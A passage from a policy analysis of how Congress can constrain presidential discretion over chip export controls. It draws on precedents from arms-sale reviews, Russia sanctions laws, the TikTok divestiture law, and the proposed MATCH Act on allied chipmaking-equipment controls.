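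The clearest recent case is a sale of eight F-16s to Pakistan. In March 2016 an attempt to bring a resolution against it to the Senate floor failed. But members of Congress objected to Pakistan using American military aid to pay for the planes, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired in May.

These examples carry over only partly to chips. Pakistan's purchase depended on American aid, while Tencent and Alibaba pay for their own chips. Congress can also block or change an arms sale by ordinary law at any time before delivery. The AWACS planes took years to arrive, so Congress could still add a condition in 1985, four years after failing to stop the sale. A chipmaker with stock on hand, however, can deliver within weeks of receiving a license.

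It is also hard to know how often holds matter, because the review is confidential and a sale that officials abandon early may leave no public trace. The known cases suggest that holds work when the executive wants to avoid a fight with Congress. The events of 2019 and 2025 show that it can get past a hold with little effort when it is willing to have that fight. A review of chip sales would start in the less favorable situation, because the administration opposes the policy behind the review.

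### The Russia sanctions law of 2017

A decision to lift sanctions resembles the H200 decision more closely than an arms sale does, because in both cases the president relaxes a restriction already in force. In 2017 members of both parties feared that Trump would drop the sanctions President Obama had imposed on Russia. They passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act by 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate, and Trump signed it on August 2, according to Akin Gump's *New Law Imposes Expansive New Sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea* (2017).

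The act wrote existing sanctions orders into law, and section 216 requires the president to report to Congress before relaxing them. The requirement covers decisions to end sanctions or waive them for a particular target. It also covers any license that "significantly alters" American policy toward Russia, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The president must then wait 30 days, or 60 days around the August recess, so that the waiting period doesn't expire while Congress is away. If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, he must wait another 12 days, and if he vetoes it, 10 more, according to PolicyRisk, which summarizes federal laws. The extra days give Congress time to attempt an override.

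### Rusal, January 2019

In April 2018 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminum producers, because the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Aluminum prices jumped, and European governments asked for relief. The Treasury issued general licenses, which are permissions open to anyone who meets their terms, so that companies could continue some of their business with Rusal, and extended them several times that year.

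On December 19, 2018, the Treasury told Congress that it would lift the sanctions on Rusal and two related companies, including Rusal's parent, En+. In return, Deripaska would cut his share of En+ from about 70 percent to less than 45 percent, and independent directors would make up a majority of its board. Critics argued that he would keep too much influence.

On January 16, 2019, 57 senators, including 11 Republicans, voted to end debate on a resolution against the Treasury's plan to lift the sanctions, three short of the 60 they needed. The next day the House voted 362 to 53 against the plan. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on January 27.

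With three more votes in the Senate, the resolution would have gone to Trump, who could have vetoed it. The House had far more than the 290 votes needed to override a veto, but the Senate was ten short of the 67 it needed. A requirement that Congress approve the relief would have blocked it, since the House opposed it by almost seven to one.

The review forced the Treasury to set out the terms of its agreement in public and defend them for a month. Officials may also have demanded more from Deripaska because they knew Congress would examine the result. But the sanctions already gave them leverage by threatening his business, so the review's effect on the terms is uncertain.

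### How officials eased sanctions in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 act covers executive orders that were in force on August 1, 2017. Most of the sanctions imposed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 rest on an order from April 2021. The Treasury could therefore remove names listed under that order without the 30-day wait, as it did in April 2025 with Karina Rotenberg, the wife of the Russian businessman Boris Rotenberg.

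General licenses are another way around the review. Semmelman's *OFAC Issues General License Authorizing Certain Transactions* describes one that the Treasury issued on March 12, 2026, allowing certain transactions needed to sell, deliver or unload Russian crude oil and petroleum products. Under the 2017 act, a license needs review only if it significantly alters policy toward Russia, and the executive branch makes that judgment first, so officials can treat a broad license as a technical adjustment.

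The following month Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed to widen the review. The U.S. Senate's *NOPE Act* (2026) would keep the wider rules in place until the secretary of state certified that Russia had ended the war and committed to a settlement that compensated Ukraine. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also let some energy relief take effect during the review, for example to protect a tanker's crew or to meet another country's urgent economic need. This exception addresses the main practical objection to a mandatory wait, that energy shortages can develop in less than 30 days.

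### The sanctions act of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, named for the senator who championed it and died in July. The Senate had passed it 86 to 11. Trump had supported the bill on condition that it gave him new tariff powers and left him flexibility over sanctions, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

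Under its text as printed in the Congressional Record on July 29, the president can end sanctions on Russian targets only after certifying that Russia has stopped fighting and signed a peace agreement that Ukraine accepts. He must then wait 30 days, or 60 if he reports between July 10 and September 7, while Congress considers a resolution of disapproval.

That resolution is harder to introduce and pass than one against an arms sale. Only the majority and minority leaders, or in the Senate their designees, can introduce it. The Senate needs 60 votes to take it up and 60 to pass it. The 2019 resolutions against the Gulf arms sales passed the Senate with no more than 53 votes, so none would have passed under this rule.

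The president also has easier ways to provide relief. He can waive any sanction on a foreign person, or any tariff in the act, by certifying to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest and explaining why. The waiver can take effect immediately, although the 2017 act required a 30-day wait for waivers of the sanctions it covered. The Treasury keeps its authority to issue and extend general licenses.

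FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington research group that favors strict sanctions, called the measures "hard-to-unwind". It noted that the bill wrote existing executive-order sanctions into law, including those on people already listed, so a president could not quietly revoke them. This closes much of the gap left by the 2017 act, which did not cover the 2021 order. Three House Democrats argued that the act would expand the president's tariff powers "while failing to mandate sanctions on Russia", according to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026). The bill does direct the president to impose sanctions, but their criticism is fair in practice, because he can suspend each one with a written finding, and Congress has no set period in which to review it.

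| | Arms sales | Russia sanctions, 2017 act | Russia sanctions, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs advance notice | Sales above set values | Ending or waiving sanctions; licenses that significantly alter policy | Ending sanctions or tariffs; waivers, with no wait |
| Waiting period | 15 or 30 days | 30 days, or 60 around the August recess | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Senate votes needed to pass a disapproval | Simple majority | 60 to end debate | 60 |
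| Votes needed after a veto | Two-thirds of both chambers | Two-thirds of both chambers | Two-thirds of both chambers |
| Ways to avoid the wait | Emergency declaration | License that officials judge minor | Waiver or general license |

A president who wants to ease a restriction can choose the legal route with the fewest conditions. The demanding test for ending the 2026 sanctions therefore matters most to a president who wants to end them formally and permanently, because a waiver or license is enough to let a particular bank or oil shipment through. A chip law with a strict rule for removing a control but a national-interest waiver for individual sales would have the same weakness, since the H200 decision was itself an approval of particular sales.

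The act's Russia provisions expire after five years, in September 2031. The act also extended the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 from the end of 2026 to 2031. Congress had repeatedly failed to renew the Export Administration Act in time, but it renewed the Iran law before it expired by attaching the extension to a bill that most members already wanted to pass.

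## Two laws that depended on the executive: license reporting and TikTok

The arms-sale and sanctions laws require the president to tell Congress before he acts. Congress usually learns about a chip license afterward, and until 2025 it mainly had to ask. In August 2025, a law ordered BIS to report some licenses to Congress every year. In 2024, Congress had ordered the executive to enforce a ban on TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but the president suspended enforcement for a year.

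### What Congress and the public can see

ECRA requires the Commerce Department to keep license applications, licenses and evidence from investigations confidential unless the secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest (U.S. Code, *§ 4820. Enforcement*). The public cannot get them through freedom-of-information requests. Companies have a fair reason to want this secrecy, since an application names the customer, the product and the price, which a competitor could use.

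The public can learn more about licensed arms sales than about licensed sales of H200s. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the State Department normally cannot withhold the countries, types and quantities of the arms it licenses.

The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can ask for any license information, and Commerce must provide it. This gives the minority party a power it rarely has, because it normally cannot issue subpoenas. The committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The clause sets no deadline for Commerce to answer and no penalty if it refuses.

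Committees had used this power before the chip dispute. In 2023 BIS gave its licensing decisions on Chinese firms on the Entity List to Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which published a breakdown. BIS replied in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that approval figures can mislead, because exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed, many licenses go partly unused, and a listed firm may be only a middleman in the sale. It added that most of those licenses covered low-technology goods. The point about low-technology goods does not apply to the H200, but the point about unused licenses does, since Nvidia delivered far fewer chips than BIS approved.

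### The transparency act of 2025

Committee members of both parties complained during the first Trump administration and the Biden administration that BIS answered them late and with little detail (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a reporting bill by 43 votes to 0, and a supporter told the House in September 2024 that it would require a report every 90 days (Congressional Record, 2024). The version that became law requires one report a year.

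Trump signed U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) on August 19, 2025. For each application it covers, BIS must report:

- the applicant, the buyer and the buyer's location
- the item, its estimated value and the date of the application
- the decision

BIS must also report totals for all the applications, and the date, place and result of its checks on how buyers use the goods. The reports go to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Everything in them except the totals is confidential.

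The act covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the act does not use that list. Neither was on either BIS list at the end of 2025, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found no additions to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, after 143 in 2025. The largest known H200 approvals would therefore fall outside the report. BIS also decides who goes on its lists, so it largely decides which sales it has to report.

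Purchases that need no license never appear in the reports either. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Singapore is not under an arms embargo, and most chip sales there needed no license until November 2026. BIS must also leave out anything that might jeopardize an investigation. That could now cover a lot, since the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia over suspected smuggling, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

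Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that the act gives Congress no information it could not already request. The advantage is that Congress no longer has to know what to ask for. Exporters saw a risk that the reports would leak. One lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that a company could sue over a leaked report, but "the damage at that point has already been done".

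The first report was due by August 19, 2026. Neither BIS nor the two committees appears to have announced that it arrived. BIS may still have met the deadline, because the committees could not publish most of the report without a vote. But outsiders cannot tell whether BIS is obeying the law, and the act has no penalty if it is not. The act also makes the duty "subject to the availability of appropriations", so BIS could cite a lack of money as a reason not to report.

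Congress had already required an annual report when it passed ECRA in 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4823. Consultation with other agencies on commodity classification* and the section after it, Commerce must report by December 31 on the past fiscal year, including rule changes and a summary of licenses for sales to proscribed persons. The report must be unclassified, but a summary of licenses would not reveal who bought which chips.

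### What committees asked for in 2026

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used the request power on July 23, 2026, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She requested documents about a gap that BIS had opened when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. In January 2025, after Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, BIS told chip factories to presume that their advanced chips needed an export license unless they had checked the customer. That presumption relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement, so without that requirement a factory might again ship to an unvetted middleman. Warren wrote because Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had not confirmed that the bureau was still enforcing the requirement.

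The requests multiplied after newspapers reported on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. On November 11 Warren and Senator Chris Coons asked three departments and offices to preserve their records on chip exports and confirm within six days that they had. The next day the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees made a similar request about the H200 licenses and the 25 percent tariff (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). On November 18 Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, asked Commerce and Nvidia for briefings (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). Two House Democrats set a December 1 deadline for documents on Nvidia's contacts with the officials investigating Megaspeed (EconoTimes, *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed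 Export Probe*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Lutnick agreed in mid-November to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10. On December 1 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, said Lutnick had backed out and that he would vote to subpoena him (Hanson 2026, *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*). The next day Lutnick agreed to appear on December 17. On December 3 the committee authorized its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena Lutnick if he does not appear, by a voice vote with no audible opposition (Lotz and Pantazi 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). The Republican-led committee had to threaten a secretary in their own party's cabinet to get public testimony about a policy that was then almost a year old.

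Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated 11 days after he resigned, answered questions himself at that day's hearing. Senator Andy Kim said Nvidia's general counsel had testified the day before that Commerce let him help shape export rules before issuing them, and that he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If so, some companies the controls were meant to restrict saw drafts, while the law entitles Congress only to advance notice of amendments.

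### How a report can protect a control

A report can make a policy harder to sustain, though it cannot stop a sale. It creates a record that officials must later defend, alerts opponents to changes, and gives them evidence. The license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish on November 19 did all three. According to Inquisitr, every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as low. Yet Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Chairman Mast called fake companies and whose offices *The New York Times* had reportedly found empty. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Defense Department's list, received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total.

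The same records also helped the policy's defenders. BIS stressed that Congress had received the denials too, and Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said officials did not seem to be approving every application. Complete figures are better for both sides than a leaked list of approvals.

The main weakness was the timing. The public saw the records six months after the last approvals. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China and BIS had tightened its rules for foreign data centers, so the release caused neither change. The release may matter more to legislation. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) credits Huang's affair and testimony with reviving the chip bills in Congress, and the license records give the bills' sponsors more relevant evidence.

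A chip law could avoid these failures by making the report a condition of the sale. If a license for a large shipment took effect only after BIS had notified the committees and a set period had passed, as with arms sales, the exporter would have a strong interest in getting BIS to file on time, and the law would not need to penalize officials. The notice should cover every controlled chip going to a country of concern, whichever lists the buyer is on. Congress could also adopt the arms-sale rule on secrecy, publishing the type and number of chips by country while keeping prices and contract terms confidential. Commerce could still undermine such a law by declining to apply it, and the TikTok case shows that this can happen even to a law that Congress passed by large majorities and the Supreme Court upheld.

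### The TikTok law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law on April 24, 2024, as part of a foreign aid package that passed the House 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance still controlled TikTok after January 19, 2025, the law barred American companies from distributing it in their app stores or hosting its data. Violators faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who gained access as a result, or a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

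The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a buyer had made significant progress and that binding legal agreements were in place. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, accepting that Congress could act to keep China from collecting data on tens of millions of Americans.

On the evening of January 18, TikTok shut down its service in the United States, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The service came back the next day, after President-elect Trump promised an order protecting the companies that kept it running. After taking office on January 20, he told the attorney general not to enforce the act, and he renewed that instruction four times. He did not use the act's 90-day extension.

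| Order signed | Enforcement suspended until | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 | No sale agreed |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 | A near-agreement had stalled after new US tariffs on China |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 | Trade talks with Beijing |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | Framework agreed with China in Madrid |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 | Trump approved the planned sale |

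The sale closed on January 22, 2026, 368 days after the legal deadline. A joint venture with mostly American and allied investors took over the American app. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

### The assurances to companies

In the first order, Trump relied on his constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign policy and said he needed time to consult his advisers. Besides pausing enforcement, the order directed the attorney general to send each company a letter saying it had not broken the law and had no liability for what it did during the suspension or in the hours before the order.

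Apple and Google restored TikTok to their stores on February 13, 26 days after removing it, and only after Attorney General Pam Bondi had written to them. The letters became public in July 2025 after Tony Tan, a software engineer, sued for them under the freedom-of-information law. Bondi wrote that the act, properly read, did not infringe the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs, and that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against the companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle received similar letters.

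These assurances may not bind a future administration. The government usually has five years to sue for a civil penalty, and it is doubtful that an attorney general can give up claims that Congress created without a settlement or a court's approval. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, warned in January 2025 that companies could still face ruinous liability, including in suits by shareholders and state attorneys general.

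### Why few people could sue

Congress gave only the attorney general the power to enforce the act. In his first order, Trump called any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it an encroachment on executive power and told the attorney general to resist such attempts.

A plaintiff in federal court must also show a concrete injury, and TikTok, its users and the app stores all gained from the delay. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue on the grounds that the executive has weakened their votes, and in 2023 that states could not challenge how strictly the federal government pursued immigration arrests. Since 1985 it has told courts to presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

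Competitors had the strongest case that they were injured, since TikTok takes advertising from them. But Google, which owns YouTube, had one of the letters, and any other company would have had to oppose a popular app and a president who could hurt it in many other ways. Chip licensing is no easier to challenge in court, because ECRA shields it from most lawsuits.

### The argument over the delay

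There are serious arguments for the delay. Congress wanted a sale rather than a ban, and a sale needed Beijing's consent because China restricts the export of recommendation algorithms. Shutting down the app, which 170 million Americans used, would have destroyed the business the government wanted sold. The deadline fell on the Biden administration's last full day, and the White House had said that enforcement must fall to the next administration. Presidents of both parties have put off enforcing laws, as the Obama administration did with a requirement that employers provide health insurance. Control of the American app did change hands in January 2026.

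Critics who accept most of this could still object that Congress had already decided how long a sale could delay the ban. The 90-day extension would have ended on April 19, 2025, and when Trump took office he could not have certified that binding agreements existed, because there were none. Some legal scholars compared Bondi's letters to the dispensing power, by which English kings excused favored subjects from acts of Parliament until 1689. The letters tried to remove the liability itself, whereas a prosecutor who declines to bring a case leaves the law in place for a successor to enforce.

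The delay also let Trump bargain over a legal requirement. In March 2025 he suggested he might lower tariffs on China if it approved a sale. The eventual deal has weak points too. The joint venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm, although the act ruled out cooperating with ByteDance to operate one, and ByteDance's stake is just under the 20 percent at which the act would treat the app as foreign-controlled. The act let the president decide whether a sale was sufficient.

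### A chip law that officials might not enforce

The TikTok precedent matters for chips only if Congress takes away BIS's power to approve sales. As long as BIS can issue licenses, a president who favors sales can allow them without ignoring the law. If Congress banned H200 sales to China outright, he might tell BIS and the Justice Department not to act against companies that shipped the chips, much as BIS declined to enforce its own diffusion rule in May 2025.

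Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks despite a public promise and a signed order, because the possible penalties were enormous and only the attorney general's letters reassured them. Their caution suggests that the easiest way to protect chip export controls is for Congress to bar officials from waiving liability for past shipments and to give the government ten years to sue. An exporter would then have to consider the next two administrations as well as the current one. Nvidia's board might not accept that risk for sales that have brought in so little of its revenue.

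Letting private parties enforce the ban would be stronger but legally riskier. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that such plaintiffs have standing. A similar clause would let an Nvidia employee who knew of illegal shipments sue the company. But the Justice Department can ask judges to dismiss false-claims cases over the plaintiff's objection, so Congress would have to restrict that power. Some judges also doubt that this kind of private enforcement is constitutional. Companies would also face suits over honest mistakes in a technical field, which is a reason to limit the clause to sales the statute plainly prohibits.

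## Allied controls on chipmaking equipment since 2023

A law that stopped every sale of American chips to China would not stop Chinese companies from buying equipment to make their own. American companies design the leading AI chips, but Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment used to manufacture chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips onto silicon. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon make other chipmaking machines.

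When BIS issued its October 2022 rules, which restricted equipment as well as chips, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later said she had to make "damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan", South Korea or Europe. Both remarks appear in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study of what America's allies can control.

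### The 2023 understanding

By February 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly agreed to limit sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. They published no joint text, so outsiders know the deal mainly from press reports and the rules each government then issued.

In June 2023 the Dutch government issued its Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors, which required export licenses for machines that had not previously needed them. The European Union has no power to order such controls, so the Dutch used an article of EU export law that lets a member state act alone for reasons of public security. Japan required licenses for 23 types of equipment under a trade law dating from 1949. Neither country needed a new act of parliament, and a later government could presumably shorten either list just as easily.

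Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September, 11 months after the American rules. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites.

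The allied controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens would still be free to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, while Americans needed a license even if they handled no controlled goods. The deal included no equivalent of the Entity List and no special controls on goods for Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. Governments also review license applications differently. BIS generally presumed that it would refuse chip sales to China, but Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not review equipment applications that way. Much of the policy therefore depends on individual licensing decisions, which do not appear in the published lists.

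### What allied law allows

CSIS compared the powers of several governments in early 2025. The table shows its findings for the three parties to the 2023 deal.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control items that no multilateral list covers | Yes | Yes, for public security or human rights | Yes |
| Restrict named foreign companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
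| Restrict an unlisted item because of its use | Yes, including for making advanced chips | Mainly for weapons of mass destruction and military uses | For weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Restrict services by its own citizens | Yes, including help in making advanced chips in China | For weapons of mass destruction | For weapons of mass destruction |
| Control goods made in other countries | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

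Part of the gap exists because governments interpret similar rules differently. In 2022 BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, which brought engineers' services under an existing control. The allies interpret their own rules more narrowly.

Japan's lack of power over goods made abroad has already undermined one of its export controls. In 2019 it began requiring individual licenses to export three chemicals used in chipmaking to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not reach.

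CSIS attributes the allies' slowness to limited enforcement capacity and political will as well as weak laws, since the Netherlands and Japan acted in 2023 with powers they already had. This matters for any plan for durable controls, because a better Dutch statute would not help much if ministers did not want to use it.

### American pressure on foreign companies

Washington's strongest tool is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad and which BIS used against Huawei in 2020. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to some foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip. BIS counts a chip as American if a factory made it with American tools, a definition that CSIS judges to cover effectively every chip. A machine built in Europe or Asia can therefore need a US license because of an ordinary chip in its control unit.

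The December 2024 BIS rule covered equipment and high-bandwidth memory sold from South Korea, but left open an exemption if the country adopted equivalent controls. This gave allies an incentive to align their rules, because an ally that did so would regain control over its own companies' licenses. However, BIS creates these exemptions by regulation and can remove them the same way.

China has pushed against allied alignment with U.S. controls. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that closer alignment with Washington "will not be without consequences". On April 7, 2026, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. A company in ASML's position could face Chinese penalties for refusing a sale that could expose it to U.S. penalties.

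### American loosening and its effect on allies

The American reversals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned chips, so the Netherlands and Japan had little to copy directly. Allied governments had protested against the diffusion rule and wanted the loosening that came with its end in May 2025. The H20 and H200 decisions did not change Dutch or Japanese law, which covers chipmaking machines and rests on each country's own authority.

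Those decisions weakened the American case for asking allies to give up more sales. In the spring of 2026, members of Congress proposed to make ASML give up more of its Chinese business while BIS was approving nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why a Dutch company should lose customers to slow an industry that American companies had permission to supply. In public, though, Dutch ministers have objected on the grounds that the Netherlands should decide its own export policy.

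### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House on April 2, 2026, with ten cosponsors from both parties. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a Senate bill of the same name on April 13, with Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as a cosponsor.

The House bill would ban exports of certain machines to anywhere in China. It covers equipment that American rules can reach and that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The initial list would include every deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machine. These machines are a generation older than EUV and project light onto the silicon through a layer of water. According to FDD Action (2026), Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older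 DUV machines and use them to make advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. The original list also included cryogenic etching tools, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that a later amendment dropped the blanket ban on them.

The bill would also cut off advanced-chip plants in countries of concern from almost any item with American content or technology. The same restriction would cover the facilities of Huawei, four Chinese chipmakers (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong) and Chinese makers of chip equipment. The bill exempts advanced-chip plants that foreign companies already own in China.

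The secretary of state and the head of BIS would start talks with allies immediately and have 60 days to list the machines and factories. On day 150, they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that had not. BIS would then have to apply American controls to machines from the named countries, either directly or by restricting the machines' American components. If a named country later adopted equivalent controls, officials could lift the American controls on its exports. If they then found that the country had weakened its rules, they would have 60 days to restore the American controls.

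Baumgartner offered a looser version in June as an amendment to the House defense bill. The three texts would let officials keep different amounts of discretion.

| | House bill, April 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Baumgartner's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Extension | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days |
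| When BIS must extend US controls | Officials do not certify that all allies have aligned | Officials certify that a particular ally has not aligned and that diplomacy has failed | Officials do not certify that all allies have aligned |
| Servicing at restricted factories | License, with a policy of denial | License, with a policy of denial | License, with no stated policy of denial |

The House texts require BIS to tighten controls if officials say nothing, while the Senate bill requires officials to first declare that talks with a friendly government have failed and that more delay would materially harm American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands would find that declaration hard to make.

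All three versions let an ally satisfy the law with different rules that have "the same practical effect". That is sensible, since Dutch law has no Entity List, but it leaves officials to judge whether the effect is the same. Baumgartner's amendment would also let them send Congress some of the certifications in confidence. Both House texts adopt ECRA's exemption from most lawsuits. If a secretary wrongly certified that Japan had aligned, two committees would therefore question the decision, but a court probably wouldn't review it.

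### The softened terms on servicing

Lithography machines need continual servicing from the companies that build them. The bills define servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. FDD Action argued that stopping this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

Unlike controls on chips, a servicing ban would gradually make machines already in China less useful, because they depend on their makers' engineers. The ban would also weaken the incentive to stockpile that 150 days' notice would otherwise create.

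Negotiators dropped the outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that companies such as ASML would instead need American permission, and that allies would still have 150 days to align. Baumgartner's June text had already made a similar concession, though one of its reporting clauses requires officials to review servicing applications "under the same standard". The text does not specify whether that means the presumption of denial that applies to sales.

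A license requirement without a firm standard would give BIS the same discretion it has over the H200, including the ability to offer licenses as a concession in trade talks.

### Objections and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December 2026, and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) collected these remarks. Its publisher, People's Daily Online, is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicizing a split among allies, but Dutch reporting describes the same positions.

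ASML's objection is partly financial. It expects China to supply about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The company also argues that a forced cutoff would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report citing the trade paper Digitimes. Members of the Dutch parliament have backed their government, and some want protection for ASML at the European level. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would also lose business.

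The sponsors reply that current controls are already unequal because American toolmakers have lost Chinese sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors can still make. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents uniform rules as serving "our collective national security". In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Representative Baumgartner's office, Representative Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, said that China uses American and allied equipment to modernize its military. An endorsement published by Senator Ricketts's office (2026) supported alignment "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary".

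ASML's warning about Chinese toolmakers has some merit, since a factory that cannot buy Dutch machines has good reason to pay for worse domestic ones and help improve them. But Beijing was already committed to building its own chip industry. The bills also partly address the concern, because their general test covers only machines that China cannot yet match. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool is a match if chipmakers outside countries of concern would be indifferent between it and the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. The 1997 computer law had no such test. The House texts weaken this safeguard by keeping a minimum list that would remain even if Chinese machines caught up.

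The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. In 1982 four allied governments ordered their companies to defy American controls on pipeline equipment. American law now reaches much further into foreign products, and ASML depends on American components, so open defiance would hurt it more. The Dutch government has chosen to lobby instead. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington for December 9 and 10.

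It is uncertain whether the bill will pass this year. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who supports limits on chip technology, thought the chip bill was too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027.

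### A new committee on the CoCom model

The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot coordinate allied controls on chipmaking equipment because Russia can block any addition to its lists. Even an uncontested addition can take up to three years. Like-minded governments have tried adopting similar controls outside those lists, a workaround officials call "Wassenaar minus one". Because it is informal, no participant can hold another to it.

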